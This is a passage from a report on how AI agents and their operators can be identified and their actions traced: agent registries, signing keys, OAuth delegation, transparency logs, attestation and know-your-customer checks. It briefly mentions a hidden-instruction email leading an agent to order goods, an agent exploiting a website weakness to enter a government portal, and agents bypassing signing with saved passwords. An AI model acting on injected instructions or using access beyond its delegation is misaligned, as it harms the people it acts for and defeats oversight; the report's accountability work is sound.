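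|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name | The identifier can stay the same | Same Agent-ID | Same identifier, and no other agent can take the old handle | Updates are possible, with no detail on names |
| New model | The attributes can show the change | Same Agent-ID, with no model field among the identifiers in each record | Same identifier, with model details kept out of the registry | Not covered |
| New operator | The attributes can show the change, but the initial user still defines the instance | New Agent-ID | Same identifier, with no operator field | Not covered |
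| Copied agent | A separate instance, ideally with a link to its ancestor | Same Agent-ID if the copy includes the signing key | A copied software key works for both agents, but a key in a chip stays behind | One code per agent, with no detail on copies |

**New name.** Renaming causes the least trouble, because all four designs separate the identifier from the agent's name. Drake also addresses the problem Steinberger had with Clawdbot's old handle. A lapsed handle stays reserved for the same agent. If somebody wins a dispute over a handle, the registry permanently retires it instead of giving it to the winner, which removes the incentive to seize names. A retired handle stops working, as the Clawdbot project's old web domains did, so Drake requires services to use the permanent identifier in records they intend to keep.

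**New model.** An identifier that stays the same when the model changes may hide the change. Neither Hood's identifiers nor Drake's registry would show which model produced the order for 400 wheels. Chan and colleagues' attributes could include the model, but somebody would have to update them every time the harness switched models. It seems more practical to leave the exact times of the switches in the session log and have the registry entry show where that log is. The registry could still list the agent's usual model, which the wholesaler needs to know when deciding whether to test Finch again.

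**New operator.** Hood and Drake take opposite approaches to a sale. Under Hood's scheme, Tomas's purchase produces a new Agent-ID, because the software calculates the ID from a document that includes the owner's identifier. The wholesaler would notice immediately that it had a new customer. But it might not learn that this was the agent it had dealt with since March, because Hood doesn't require the new identity to link to the old one, and none of the log's five events is a transfer. Hood's two drafts also conflict. The identifier draft requires the platform to reissue the Agent Genesis after a sale, but the log draft, dated six days earlier, states that an Agent Genesis is never reissued.

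A clean break would let Rosa escape complaints against Finch by selling it to a company she controlled and starting again with a new ID. Requiring a link between the old and new IDs would prevent this without leaving Rosa responsible for what Tomas does later.

Drake's identifier is designed to survive a change of operator, so Finch's history would stay in one place. But if Tomas took over the computer with the chip inside, he could sign as Finch immediately, and the registry would not show that a sale had happened. Drake advises anyone disposing of such a computer to disable its key first, using another active device, or else to retire the identity. If Rosa retired it, Tomas would have to start again with a new identity, and he couldn't use that chip to get one at the sovereign tier.

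Rosa could instead approve a security token belonging to Tomas and then disable her own device. The registry would record a change of devices on that date, just as it would if Rosa had replaced a broken computer. The wholesaler would still need a separate, dated statement that Tomas had taken over.

A registry can't record a sale unless someone reports it. Under Hood's scheme, Rosa has a reason to report the sale, because until she does, she remains the named owner and will receive any complaint about Tomas's orders. Car sellers have a similar reason to notify the licensing authority. An owner who registered under a false name has no such reason, so the incentive depends on how carefully the governance platform checked the name at registration.

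**Copied agent.** When Tomas copies Finch's directories to the second shop, the result depends mainly on where the signing key is. Under Hood's scheme, a copy that includes the key has the same Agent-ID and continues from the same last record, so the next record from each agent would contain that record's hash. An auditor who collected both new records could tell from the shared hash that two programs had been using one identity, but not which of them was in the second shop. An auditor with records from only one agent would see an unbroken chain.

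If Finch's key is in a TPM, the second agent can't sign as Finch from its new computer. Tomas would have to enrol it separately or add the second computer's chip to Finch's identity, which Drake permits. If he added the chip, both agents would have the same identifier but sign with different keys. The credential an agent presents to a service normally includes its public key. If the wholesaler had kept those keys, it could tell which computer had sent the order for 400 wheels, and Tomas could say which shop that computer was in.

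This works only if the copies run on different machines. Two agents on one computer can both sign with the same chip, and so can malware. Drake states that hardware protection doesn't stop a compromised agent from acting under its own identity.

The wholesaler needs three features that no single design combines. These are an identifier that survives a new name or machine, which Drake's registry provides, an owner's name that somebody has checked, which Hood's design provides in principle, and links between copies, which Chan and colleagues suggest. The features are compatible. For example, a registry could attach a dated list of owners to Drake's permanent identifier. However, a permanent identifier with an owner's name attached reduces privacy, because every service that sees it can connect the owner's activities. Hood would let a platform replace a private person's name with a pseudonym,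 and an agent could also use a different pseudonym with each service.

### Agents that nobody registers

One objection to all four designs is that a registry contains only the agents somebody has enrolled. An operator who hides as carefully as MJ Rathbun's did is unlikely to give their name to a registry.

The usual reply is that services can refuse unregistered agents. Hood goes furthest, requiring software that follows AGTP to refuse any action by an agent whose ID doesn't lead to a record. If the agent has a record but its Owner-ID doesn't lead to an identifiable owner, the software treats the agent as experimental, even if other evidence suggests it is trustworthy. Drake leaves the decision to each service, which might accept every tier for a public chat room but only the sovereign and portable tiers for payments.

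Chan and colleagues prefer milder pressure. A payment service could limit how many requests it accepts from agents without IDs, but they think such agents should still be able to use services. They also suggest rewarding agents that have IDs, which might be allowed to skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out software. They point out that HTTPS, which uses encryption and certificates to secure connections to websites, became normal without central enforcement because browser makers, search engines and other organisations promoted it.

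The comparison with HTTPS is encouraging for honest operators. Rosa wants the wholesaler to recognise Wren, just as a shop wants customers to know that its website is genuine. Someone who plans to deceive people doesn't want to be identified and will register only if they have to. A limit on requests would hardly have hindered Rathbun's operator, because the agent needed only one pull request and one blog post to start the dispute. Refusing agents without an ID would have been more effective, but only if both GitHub and the blog's host had done so.

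Services also have to recognise an agent before they can refuse it. An agent that uses a web browser and its operator's password can look like a person. If a website refused visitors on evidence no better than the detectors provided in Horikawa and colleagues' study, it could easily refuse more people than agents. It could avoid this by requiring everyone to prove their identity, but then people would lose their anonymity.

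Some agents don't ask for permission. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare statistics portal in June found a weakness in the website, so a rule about which agents to admit might have made no difference. A service may also not want to refuse anyone. Moltbook, for example, admitted agents freely and had confirmed owners for very few of them.

Refusal is most practical where a service already needs to know who its customer is and can wait to find out. The wholesaler could require a registered owner before giving credit, and accept prepaid orders from anybody. It would not have to work out which customers are agents, and it would have the name of somebody to bill for an order of 400 wheels on credit.

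## How can an action be tied cryptographically to one instance?

A registry entry can show that an agent exists and perhaps who owns it, but anyone can copy a registered identifier into an order form. To connect an order to the entry, the wholesaler needs a signature that only the registered instance could have made, and a record of the order that nobody could have altered afterwards.

When Rosa still ran the shop, the cycling club asked Wren for four wheels, and Wren ordered them from the wholesaler. For the order to be traceable, Wren's running program needs its own key, the club has to give the program limited authority, the program has to sign the order, and somebody other than Wren has to record the order. Different groups of engineers have worked on these steps, mostly for software in company data centres.

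### A key for one running program

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of specifications for giving cryptographic identities to *workloads*, the engineering term for running pieces of software. SPIRE is software that implements them. A large company may have thousands of workloads, and passwords stored in files are a poor way to tell them apart. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE and SPIRE together as one way to identify and authenticate agents.

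With SPIRE, a program on each machine first proves to a central server which machine it is on. When a workload requests an identity, the local program inspects it, for example by checking which user account started it. If the workload matches a rule that an administrator registered, it receives a private key and a certificate with a name such as "spiffe://shop.example/purchasing". The certificate often expires within an hour, and SPIRE renews it automatically.

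All instances registered under the same administrator's rule share one name. If Tomas registered the agents in both shops under one rule, both would be named "purchasing", and the wholesaler would see a single name. Tomas would have to write a separate rule for each shop to give each instance its own name.

The Internet-Draft *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) treats an agent as a special kind of WIMSE workload. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is an IETF working group that deals with workloads operating across several systems. The workload generates and keeps its own private key, and a short-lived credential links the matching public key to the workload's name. Unlike Moltbook's exposed tokens, which anyone who copied them could use, the credential can't be used without the private key. Kühlewind and Birkholz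 also want the credential to include a label distinguishing an AI agent from traditional software or a program that a person is operating.

Rosa has no administrator and no SPIRE server, so she would depend on the harness's developer or a hosting company to set all this up. NIST warns that when agents run on people's own computers, it is hard to keep a central register of them, and people are more likely to leave long-lived credentials in local files.

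### From the club to the agent

OAuth is the standard that lets an app use someone's calendar without having their password. The person approves the request, an authorisation server issues an access token, and the app presents the token to the calendar service. The token has an expiry time and a *scope*, which limits what the app may do. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, mainly uses OAuth for authorisation.

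OAuth calls the app a *client* and gives it a client identifier. Every installed copy of a phone app may use the same identifier, which is enough for a service that only needs to identify whose app is connecting, but doesn't show which instance of an agent acted. The confusion Flanagan reported from IETF 127 arose in a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups about these identifiers. The draft *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes one remedy, in which a client instance can present an attestation tied to its own key. Two installations of the same software could then have different keys even if they shared a client identifier.

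An OAuth extension called token exchange can also show that one party acts for another. The club's token could list the club as the subject and Wren as the actor. If Wren asked a subagent to book the delivery, the subagent could exchange Wren's token for one that lists the subagent as the current actor and Wren as the previous actor.

Authority should only shrink along the way. If *A*₀ is what the club allowed, *A*₁ what Wren passed on and *A*₂ what the subagent passed on, then:

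*A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂

Suppose the club allows $600 for wheels and delivery. Wren may give the subagent $60 for delivery, and the subagent can't then give another agent $100.

A delivery company in a different organisation can't verify this from the token alone, so it has to trust whoever issued the token. Reece (2026) points out in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, another Internet-Draft, that token exchange gives an arbitrary recipient no way to check that each step narrowed the authority, or that no intermediary replaced the club with another principal. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper on agents and access management, finds that today's frameworks handle simple cases but that delegated authority raises complex long-term questions.

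Reece sets out ten requirements for a solution but doesn't propose one. Two of them conflict. The delivery company should be able to check a token without contacting the shop's server each time, because doing so would be slow and would let the shop see every use. But the company then has to rely on a saved list of cancelled permissions. If it updates the list once a day, a permission that the club cancels at noon could still work until noon the next day.

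Another requirement is that when a purchase needs a person's approval, the approval covers the exact action, including its arguments and the principal, and works only once. An approval for four wheels could not then authorise 400. But Reece notes that such evidence proves what the software committed to showing the approver, not what the approver saw or understood. NIST adds that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them, which undermines the accountability that approvals are supposed to provide.

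### Signing the order

Wren also needs to prove that it is the rightful holder of its token. One OAuth extension, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), ties the token to a public key. With each request, Wren signs a short statement containing the web address, the request type, the time and a unique number. The server checks that the signature matches the key named in the token. A thief who found the token in a log file could not produce the signature.

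DPoP is useful where the agent already has a token for the service. Web Bot Auth, an IETF effort, also covers websites that have no earlier relationship with the agent. It works roughly as follows:

1. The agent's operator publishes one or more public keys at a standard address on its own web domain.
2. The agent signs parts of each request and adds the signature, a list of the parts it covers, the times when the signature was made and will expire, and an identifier for the key.
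3. The request also includes the address where the site can find the key.
4. The site fetches the key, checks the signature and decides how to treat the request.

This is much better than a line of text that anyone can forge. But if a company hosts agents for a million customers and signs all their requests with one key, a site can identify only the company. The site would need the company's logs to find out which customer's agent made a request. A site can attribute a request to one instance only if that instance has its own key, and Rosa would also need a web domain where she could publish it.

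Wren's signature also needs to cover the contents of the order. If it covers only the wholesaler's web address and the time, someone could change "4" to "400" in the stored copy and the signature would still be valid. Including a hash of the order in what Wren signs prevents this.

### Records from more than one party

Kühlewind and Birkholz use the example of a person who asks an agent for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket they can't cancel. The person's agent dealt with a booking agency's agent, which dealt with an airline's. Each company may have a log, but unless somebody can connect the logs, the traveller can't tell which agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

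Their architecture has every participant record its own part. The records share a tracing number, and each one refers to the event before it. There are four types:

| Record | What it would contain for the four wheels |
|---|---|
| Interaction | The club's request to Wren, and any approval |
| Delegation | The authority Wren received from the club, or gave to a subagent, with its limits |
| Action | The order as it reached the wholesaler |
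| Authorisation transition | Any change in what Wren was allowed to do, such as a higher spending limit |

If the interaction record shows four wheels and the action record shows 400, the error arose somewhere between the club and the wholesaler. The delegation records help narrow down where. An auditor can use the transition records to reconstruct what Wren was permitted to do at the time of the order, which may differ from its permissions today.

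Kühlewind and Birkholz do not trust the agent's own account, so the wholesaler's system records the request it received, independently of Wren's log. An auditing service then signs the records and submits them to a *transparency log*, a list whose keeper can add entries but where nobody can change or remove one without detection.

Such a log commonly arranges hashes in a tree. The software hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains at the top. When it accepts a record, it returns a receipt with the neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the top one. For a log of 1,048,576 records, the receipt needs only 20 hashes. If the log's keeper later reordered the records, the top hash would no longer match the one that auditors had saved. Auditors also need to compare their saved hashes, because a dishonest keeper could otherwise show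 different people different versions of the log.

A receipt makes it impossible to deny later that a record existed, but it doesn't show that the record is true. A false entry that Rosa's software submitted in March would be just as permanent as an accurate one. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore say that accountability requires an auditing service independent of the agent. Elsewhere in the draft, they allow the agent's own host to keep the records as long as it registers them in a transparency log. This costs less than an independent service, but the log protects only against later changes, so an auditor would still want the wholesaler's record for comparison.

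The draft lists three problems the architecture doesn't solve: a service that refuses to record what it received, operators who collude across all the roles, and a model whose aims differ from its user's. The first would be common in practice. If the wholesaler has an ordinary website and keeps only a list of orders, Rosa's side produces nearly all the evidence. The records can also reveal a lot about the people involved, so Kühlewind and Birkholz want the option of logging only a hash of a conversation and storing the text elsewhere.

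### Which model was running?

A signature made with Wren's key does not show which model chose the wheels. Attestation can help. When a machine starts a program in a protected environment, the hardware or trusted software calculates a hash of each component before running it and adds the result to a special register:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the component)

The register can't be set directly to a chosen value, so its final contents depend on every component and on their order. To include the model, the software in the protected environment has to hash the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced, and add that hash to the register. The hardware then signs the register's contents with a key that its manufacturer has certified. A verifier compares the signed contents with the expected values.

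Two additions make the hardware's signed statement useful for a single order. The verifier sends a random number for the hardware to include in the statement, so nobody can reuse an old one. The program adds its public key to the statement, which ties later signatures made with the matching private key to the environment the hardware measured. According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, the record can then carry a verifiable claim about "what was running" and in what configuration.

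For an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and calculate the expected hash. For a private model, outsiders have to rely on a hash that the developer publishes. They can confirm that the provider used the same weights on two dates, but they have to trust the developer's statement about how it trained the weights and whether they match a product name.

Attestation leaves out most of what makes Wren a particular instance. Wren's instructions and memory affect the order, but its memory changes every day, so a verifier has no fixed value to compare it against. The software could hash the memory files before each decision and log the hash, which would let an investigator check a saved copy later but wouldn't show whether the notes were accurate. Tomas's two agents could run identical software and produce identical measurements, in which case only the hardware keys would distinguish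 their machines. Attestation also doesn't identify the operator. An operator who controls the machine may be able to extract its attestation keys by physically attacking the hardware, as researchers have done with some processors.

Wren is also harder to attest because its harness runs in the shop but its model runs in a provider's data centre. Rosa's computer could attest the harness, but only the provider could attest the model. During the outage in May, the harness switched to a second provider, which might not offer attestation. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest recording such gaps because the absence of evidence is relevant to an audit. Attestation at the time of the order would be better evidence than a later statistical test for a swapped model.

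A *proof of inference* is a mathematical proof that a model with particular weights calculated an output from a given input. It doesn't depend on trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, similar to a hash, and then produces a proof tied to that commitment for each reply. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it doesn't reveal the weights.

These proofs require a lot of computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes per proof, an agent that made 200 model calls a day would need 50 hours of proving per day. Newer methods may be faster, but today's leading models are much larger than the one in that experiment. Proofs could still be worthwhile for a few important decisions. A proof shows that the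 model produced the order from a certain input but, like attestation, doesn't show who wrote that input.

### An order two days after the sale

Suppose Rosa created Wren's signing key in February and stored it with the agent's other files. In March she renamed the agent Finch, and in May its model changed. Neither change affected the key, so the wholesaler can verify that every order since February was signed with the same key. On 14 September Rosa sells the shop, and Tomas takes over the computer with the key on it.

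On 16 September, a signed order for 60 helmets appears in the transparency log. Rosa says she had left by then, and Tomas says he knows nothing about the order. The signature is valid, but at least four explanations fit these facts.

| What may have happened | If Tomas kept using the old key | If the parties had replaced the key and dated the order |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas's agent placed the order | Valid signature | New key, after the sale |
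| Rosa used a copy of the old key | Valid signature | Old key, after the sale, so the wholesaler should refuse it |
| The agent placed the order before the sale, and the record arrived late | Valid signature | Old key, before the sale |
| A thief who had copied the old key placed the order | Valid signature | Old key, so the thief could look like Rosa |

Replacing the key at the sale separates Tomas's orders from Rosa's. It could work like this:

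1. Tomas generates a new key pair on a device that Rosa has not used.
2. Rosa signs a statement with the old key, saying that Tomas takes over at noon on 14 September and that his public key replaces hers. Tomas signs the same statement with the new key.
3. They send the statement to the wholesaler and to the transparency log, which returns a receipt.
4. Rosa removes the old private key before she hands over the computer, and the wholesaler stops accepting signatures from it.

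Reece describes similar "continuity signatures", which let a recipient carry its trust in an organisation from one key to the next. A sale also requires the new owner's name. The fourth step matters because, if Tomas received the old key along with the files, either of them could have made a signature with it after the sale.

**Independent timestamps.** The order contains a time, but the signer could have entered any time. The log's receipt shows only that the order existed by 16 September. Kühlewind and Birkholz allow software to register a record later if the network is down, so an order that Finch signed on 13 September could first appear in the log on 16 September.

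To establish the earliest possible time of signing, the wholesaler can issue a fresh random number and require the agent to include it in the signed order. If the wholesaler issued the number at 10:02 on 16 September and the log returned its receipt at 10:04, somebody must have used the key during those two minutes. The wholesaler is a party to the dispute and might misstate when it issued the number, so it should register the number in the log too.

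A recorded model version can help identify which copy of an agent acted. Suppose Tomas moved Finch to another model on 15 September, but the record of the helmet order shows the earlier model. That would suggest that the order came from an older copy of the agent, perhaps one that Rosa kept. An operator can edit a model name in the harness's log, so the evidence is much stronger if the model's provider signed the record or can find the request in its own logs. If both owners used the same model, the version would not distinguish between them, but it would still show which developer's product to examine for a fault.

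These measures would settle most disputes between Rosa and Tomas, as long as each protected their own key. To account for the copying in October, the second shop's agent should also receive its own key on its first day.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves that somebody or something used a key, but not that the key's owner intended the action or that nobody had stolen the key.

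Services can sometimes detect a copied key. *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026) mentions a counter that goes up with every signature. If the agent in the first shop sends signature number 813 and its copy in the second shop then does the same, the wholesaler knows that something is wrong, but not which agent is the original. A restored backup would also repeat old numbers, so Bu recommends treating the counter as a warning and advises against blocking agents automatically unless the protocol has clear rules for resets and failures.

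A signature can mislead even when no one has stolen the key. A customer could send Finch an email with hidden instructions to order 60 helmets, and Finch might follow them. The right instance would then have signed the order with the right key, under authority it had. An investigator would have to read the interaction records to learn where the instructions came from.

Bu's draft asks designers to keep claims about identity, authority and action separate. A transparency receipt, for example, doesn't prove that anyone authorised the action. The draft also warns against treating attribution after an action as permission given before it. In the helmet case, a chain of valid signatures might prove that Finch ordered the helmets without showing whether anyone had allowed it to.

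Agents can also bypass the signing process. If Rosa's password for the wholesaler's website is saved in the browser that Finch uses, Finch can log in as Rosa and order helmets without signing anything. Reece calls this *ambient authority*, meaning access that the agent gets from its surroundings rather than through the recorded delegation. Reece's requirements assume that the agent has no such access, which is a hard condition to meet when the agent runs on somebody's own computer. The operator would have to remove every saved password, and the wholesaler would have to recognise and refuse agents that used ordinary logins.

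### Where the standards stand

In May 2026 Kühlewind asked the IETF to hold a session on a new effort called AUDIT. The request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), proposed a working group to define common audit records and a way to pass tracing information between services. It listed Web Bot Auth, OAuth, WIMSE and several other efforts as overlapping work. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, with no reason given in its public history.

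Kühlewind and Birkholz published a revised architecture in September, and Flanagan lists an AUDIT session among the meetings at IETF 127 in November. It was a "birds of a feather" session, where participants discuss whether the IETF should take up a subject. Such sessions do not create working groups or standards. The architecture is still an individual draft, and it lists most of the formats it needs, including those for the four record types, as possible future work.

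The work on keys is further along because established groups are doing it. According to IETF notes from July, the WIMSE group had received a lot of feedback on its credential format and hoped to finish it before the November meeting. It expected to clean up the existing text rather than start again. The OAuth group's July agenda (IETF, 2026) included talks on agent authorisation and on using HTTP signatures to prove possession of a key. Reece's and Bu's drafts are individual proposals that set out requirements or review methods, so neither gives developers anything to install.

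NIST is working on guidance for organisations that want to use existing standards. Its February concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NCCoE has since summarised the comments on a new online hub. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens in September. In October it published a second blog post on agent identity, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

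Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a separate NIST request about securing agents in general. Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and others submitted proposals for unique agent credentials, limited authority and very fast revocation. The respondents broadly agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are a good foundation but incomplete for agents. Several of these companies sell identity or security services and would benefit if these proposals became requirements.

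NIST's project will initially cover agents inside companies, where an employer controls both the agent and many of the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The first phase therefore won't cover an agent like MJ Rathbun, or the wholesaler's problem of deciding whether to trust an agent from a shop it has never dealt with. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. The guide would help companies adopt these methods but would not require them to.

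### How many agents sign their actions?

Evidence on adoption is thin and comes partly from vendors. The closest to a measurement is DataDome's finding that most requests from Meta's Muse agent are still unsigned. DataDome sells bot protection, and its finding covers only one company's agent, so it can't support an estimate for the whole web.

In August NIST, which has no product to sell, reported that many technology vendors were building registries, credentials and delegation tools for agents, and that giving agents a person's own login had "quickly become a common pattern". It based this on public comments and discussions with people in the field, and gave no counts. NIST considers SPIFFE and OAuth ready for many uses inside companies. For agents that consumers run, it says work on linking an agent's credentials to its user is at an early stage, and it expects people to keep sharing their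 passwords until the secure method is also easy.

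## Can operators be identified as banks identify their customers?

A valid signature on an order shows that somebody used Finch's key, but the wholesaler still needs to know whom to bill. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules legally require banks to establish who their customers are. The US government has proposed a similar requirement for cloud companies, and some AI developers and card networks have introduced their own checks.

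### What a bank has to find out

If Rosa opened a bank account for the bicycle shop, the bank would have four tasks:

1. *Identification:* collect her name, address and date of birth, and the shop's legal name and registration number.
2. *Verification:* compare those details with independent evidence, such as her passport and the company register.
3. *Beneficial ownership:* if a company owns the shop, find the human being who ultimately owns or controls that company.
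4. *Continuing checks:* look into payments that don't fit a bicycle shop, and update the file when the owner changes.

KYC identifies who operated an agent, which Moltbook's check of X accounts did not do. It can be fairly cheap because it checks people instead of agents. At $5 a check, Moltbook could have verified its 17,000 owners for $85,000, whereas checking each of its 1.5 million advertised agents separately would have cost $7.5 million. But a KYC file on Tomas would not show which of his two agents ordered the wheels.

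### The US proposal for cloud customers

Many operators rent the computers that their agents run on, an arrangement the industry calls "infrastructure as a service". In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), explains that foreign hackers rent American servers, carry out an attack and quickly move to replacement servers. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are, so a court order to the reseller may produce no name.

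Each provider would have had to run a customer identification programme, keep the records and make sure that its foreign resellers did the same. It would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. Providers with a good enough programme against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

The proposal concerned hackers and model training, not agents, and did not cover American customers. It would still have linked many rented machines to a verified name. In an earlier consultation, providers had told the department that they did not collect a uniform set of data, though they normally required an email address and a payment method.

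Some respondents to that consultation predicted that the rule would fail because malicious users know how to avoid identity checks. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but expected the measures to be ineffective. The trade association i2Coalition (2024) had "grave concerns" about the rule's effect on internet users' privacy and security. According to the law firm Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, others warned that honest AI developers would move to providers outside the United States.

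Akin expected a final rule anyway. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the proposal as not finalised in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order behind the provisions on AI training.

The department has since required KYC checks in a narrower setting. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), Chinese buyers of certain advanced chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Exporters must describe those procedures to the department and list intended remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The department can require this because the exporter needs a licence, but it has no similar power over someone who rents a small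 server to run a harness.

### Identity checks by AI developers

A model provider is better placed than a cloud company to connect a person with an agent's words, because its logs can link each request to an account. Some providers now verify the person behind the account, but only for certain uses.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities. An individual needs an original government photo ID and a phone, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, digital IDs or temporary paper IDs. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can access them when necessary. The wholesaler couldn't get Tomas's name just by asking Anthropic, which discloses verification data to outsiders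 only when the law requires it. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that when the checks began in April 2026, some users worried about how the companies would store and use their data.

In 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity before using its more advanced models (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025). Somebody from the organisation must show a government ID, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. A person who verifies accounts for strangers can therefore verify only about four a year.

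OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme sets stricter checks for security researchers who want the company's most capable models for cyber work. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass an ID check and a KYC check, and must log in with a passkey held on a physical device. The passkey makes a verified account much harder to steal. OpenAI seems to have postponed the passkey requirement. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* gave 1 June 2026 as the date, Biometric Update reported 1 September, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* gives 1 October. An organisation can instead attest that its own login system resists phishing, in which case OpenAI relies on the organisation to know which employee did what.

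Honest users can also fail these checks. One member of the programme wrote on OpenAI's forum that they'd had access since April but couldn't get it on a new account, even after completing the identity check again (*Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*). The reason isn't clear from the post.

These checks might not have identified the operator of MJ Rathbun. Writing a blog post and proposing a small code change are ordinary uses, so a provider that verifies people only for sensitive capabilities might never have asked for the operator's ID.

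### How Visa's "know your agent" protocol works

Payment companies use "know your agent" for checks that help a shop decide whether to deal with an agent. Visa announced one such scheme, the Trusted Agent Protocol, in October 2025. It works as follows:

1. Visa vets an agent through its Intelligent Commerce programme. Each approved agent receives its own signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.
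2. When the agent visits a shop's website, it signs its request. The signature includes the time, a session number and an identifier for the key, as set out in Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*.
3. The shop's software reconstructs the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes this as the merchant's main task. The time and session number let the shop reject a copied request that somebody sends again.
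4. The agent also indicates whether it wants to look at a product or buy it. Further data help the shop recognise the customer and take payment, Visa explained in its announcement.

Digital Transactions reports that the signature uses the same web standard as Web Bot Auth, which Mastercard and American Express are also adopting. The signature therefore also can't identify one customer's instance of a shopping assistant if all users share the assistant's key.

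For purchases, the payment card partly makes up for this. The bank that issued the card has already identified the cardholder, so a disputed order can be traced to a vetted agent and, through the bank, to a person. Neither the shop nor Visa has to identify the cardholder again. But the cardholder may not be the operator. If the cycling club's card pays for wheels that Finch orders, the card identifies the club, even if someone else operates Finch.

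An agent can also avoid the protocol by typing a card number into an ordinary checkout page. It would then look like a human customer to the shop, although the bank could still trace the card. Payment checks don't apply if the agent publishes an insult or breaks into a database without buying anything.

### An identifier for the organisation behind the agent

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of 20-character codes for companies and other legal entities. Regulators already use these legal entity identifiers (LEIs) in financial reporting. GLEIF argues that most attempts to identify agents identify only a device or a credential, but a bank or supplier needs to know on whose authority the agent acts.

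GLEIF has also developed the verifiable LEI, or vLEI, a set of signed credentials that a computer can check. Identity Week's *ISO standardises GLEIF's digital organisational identity* reports that the vLEI is now part of an international standard, and that every credential can be traced back to GLEIF. One credential confirms the organisation's identity, and another confirms that a person holds a particular role there, such as finance director.

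GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes a further credential for agents, the Agent Mandate Credential. Suppose Tomas is a director of the company that owns the shops. He could issue Finch a mandate to buy bicycle parts from the wholesaler, up to $2,000 per order, until the end of the year. With each payment instruction, Finch would present the chain of credentials from the company's LEI through Tomas's role to the mandate. The payment provider would check each signature, that nobody had revoked the mandate, and that the order was within the mandate's limits. It would refuse to pay for the 400 wheels if they cost more than $2,000.

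This identifies both the operator and the source of the agent's authority. In *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*, Kech (2026) argues that the organisation stays the same while the technology changes. Renaming Finch or replacing its model would not change the company's LEI. GLEIF's paper also suggests that controlling what agents may do could be more practical for now than agreeing on a universal identity for them. Kech is GLEIF's chief executive, and GLEIF would benefit if companies took this advice.

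The mandate is still a proposal and has no formal data format. Payment providers have no standard way to check it, and GLEIF hasn't settled whether an agent could pass part of its mandate to a subagent. The mandate also doesn't prove that the agent is running the software its issuer approved. Kech's example of a company's customer-service agent with a vLEI is a hackathon prototype. Hood has drafted a way to record an LEI as the owner in an agent's founding document, which could supply part of the owner information that his main proposal leaves undefined.

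An LEI also reveals less about ownership than a bank's search for the beneficial owner. It identifies a legal entity, which can exist only on paper. The role credential adds a person, but that person could be a *nominee*, someone paid to serve as a director on another's behalf. How much an LEI reveals about an agent's operator therefore depends partly on how carefully somebody checked the people who set up the company.

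### 7,466 requests for an anonymous company

Researchers have tested this kind of identification on *shell companies*, which have no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international anti-money-laundering standards, requires that authorities be able to find a shell company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. In practice, their ability to do so depends on the firms that form and sell such companies.

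*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports an experiment on 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. The researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails asking what a company would cost and which identity documents they would have to provide. Some emails came from an apparently low-risk customer, while others suggested corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the international rules, or offered extra money for anonymity. The researchers assigned these versions to firms at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording.

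Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. The 22% figure understates the problem because the replies include refusals. Based on the breakdown in a later paper, about 30% of the firms willing to form a company asked for no identification.

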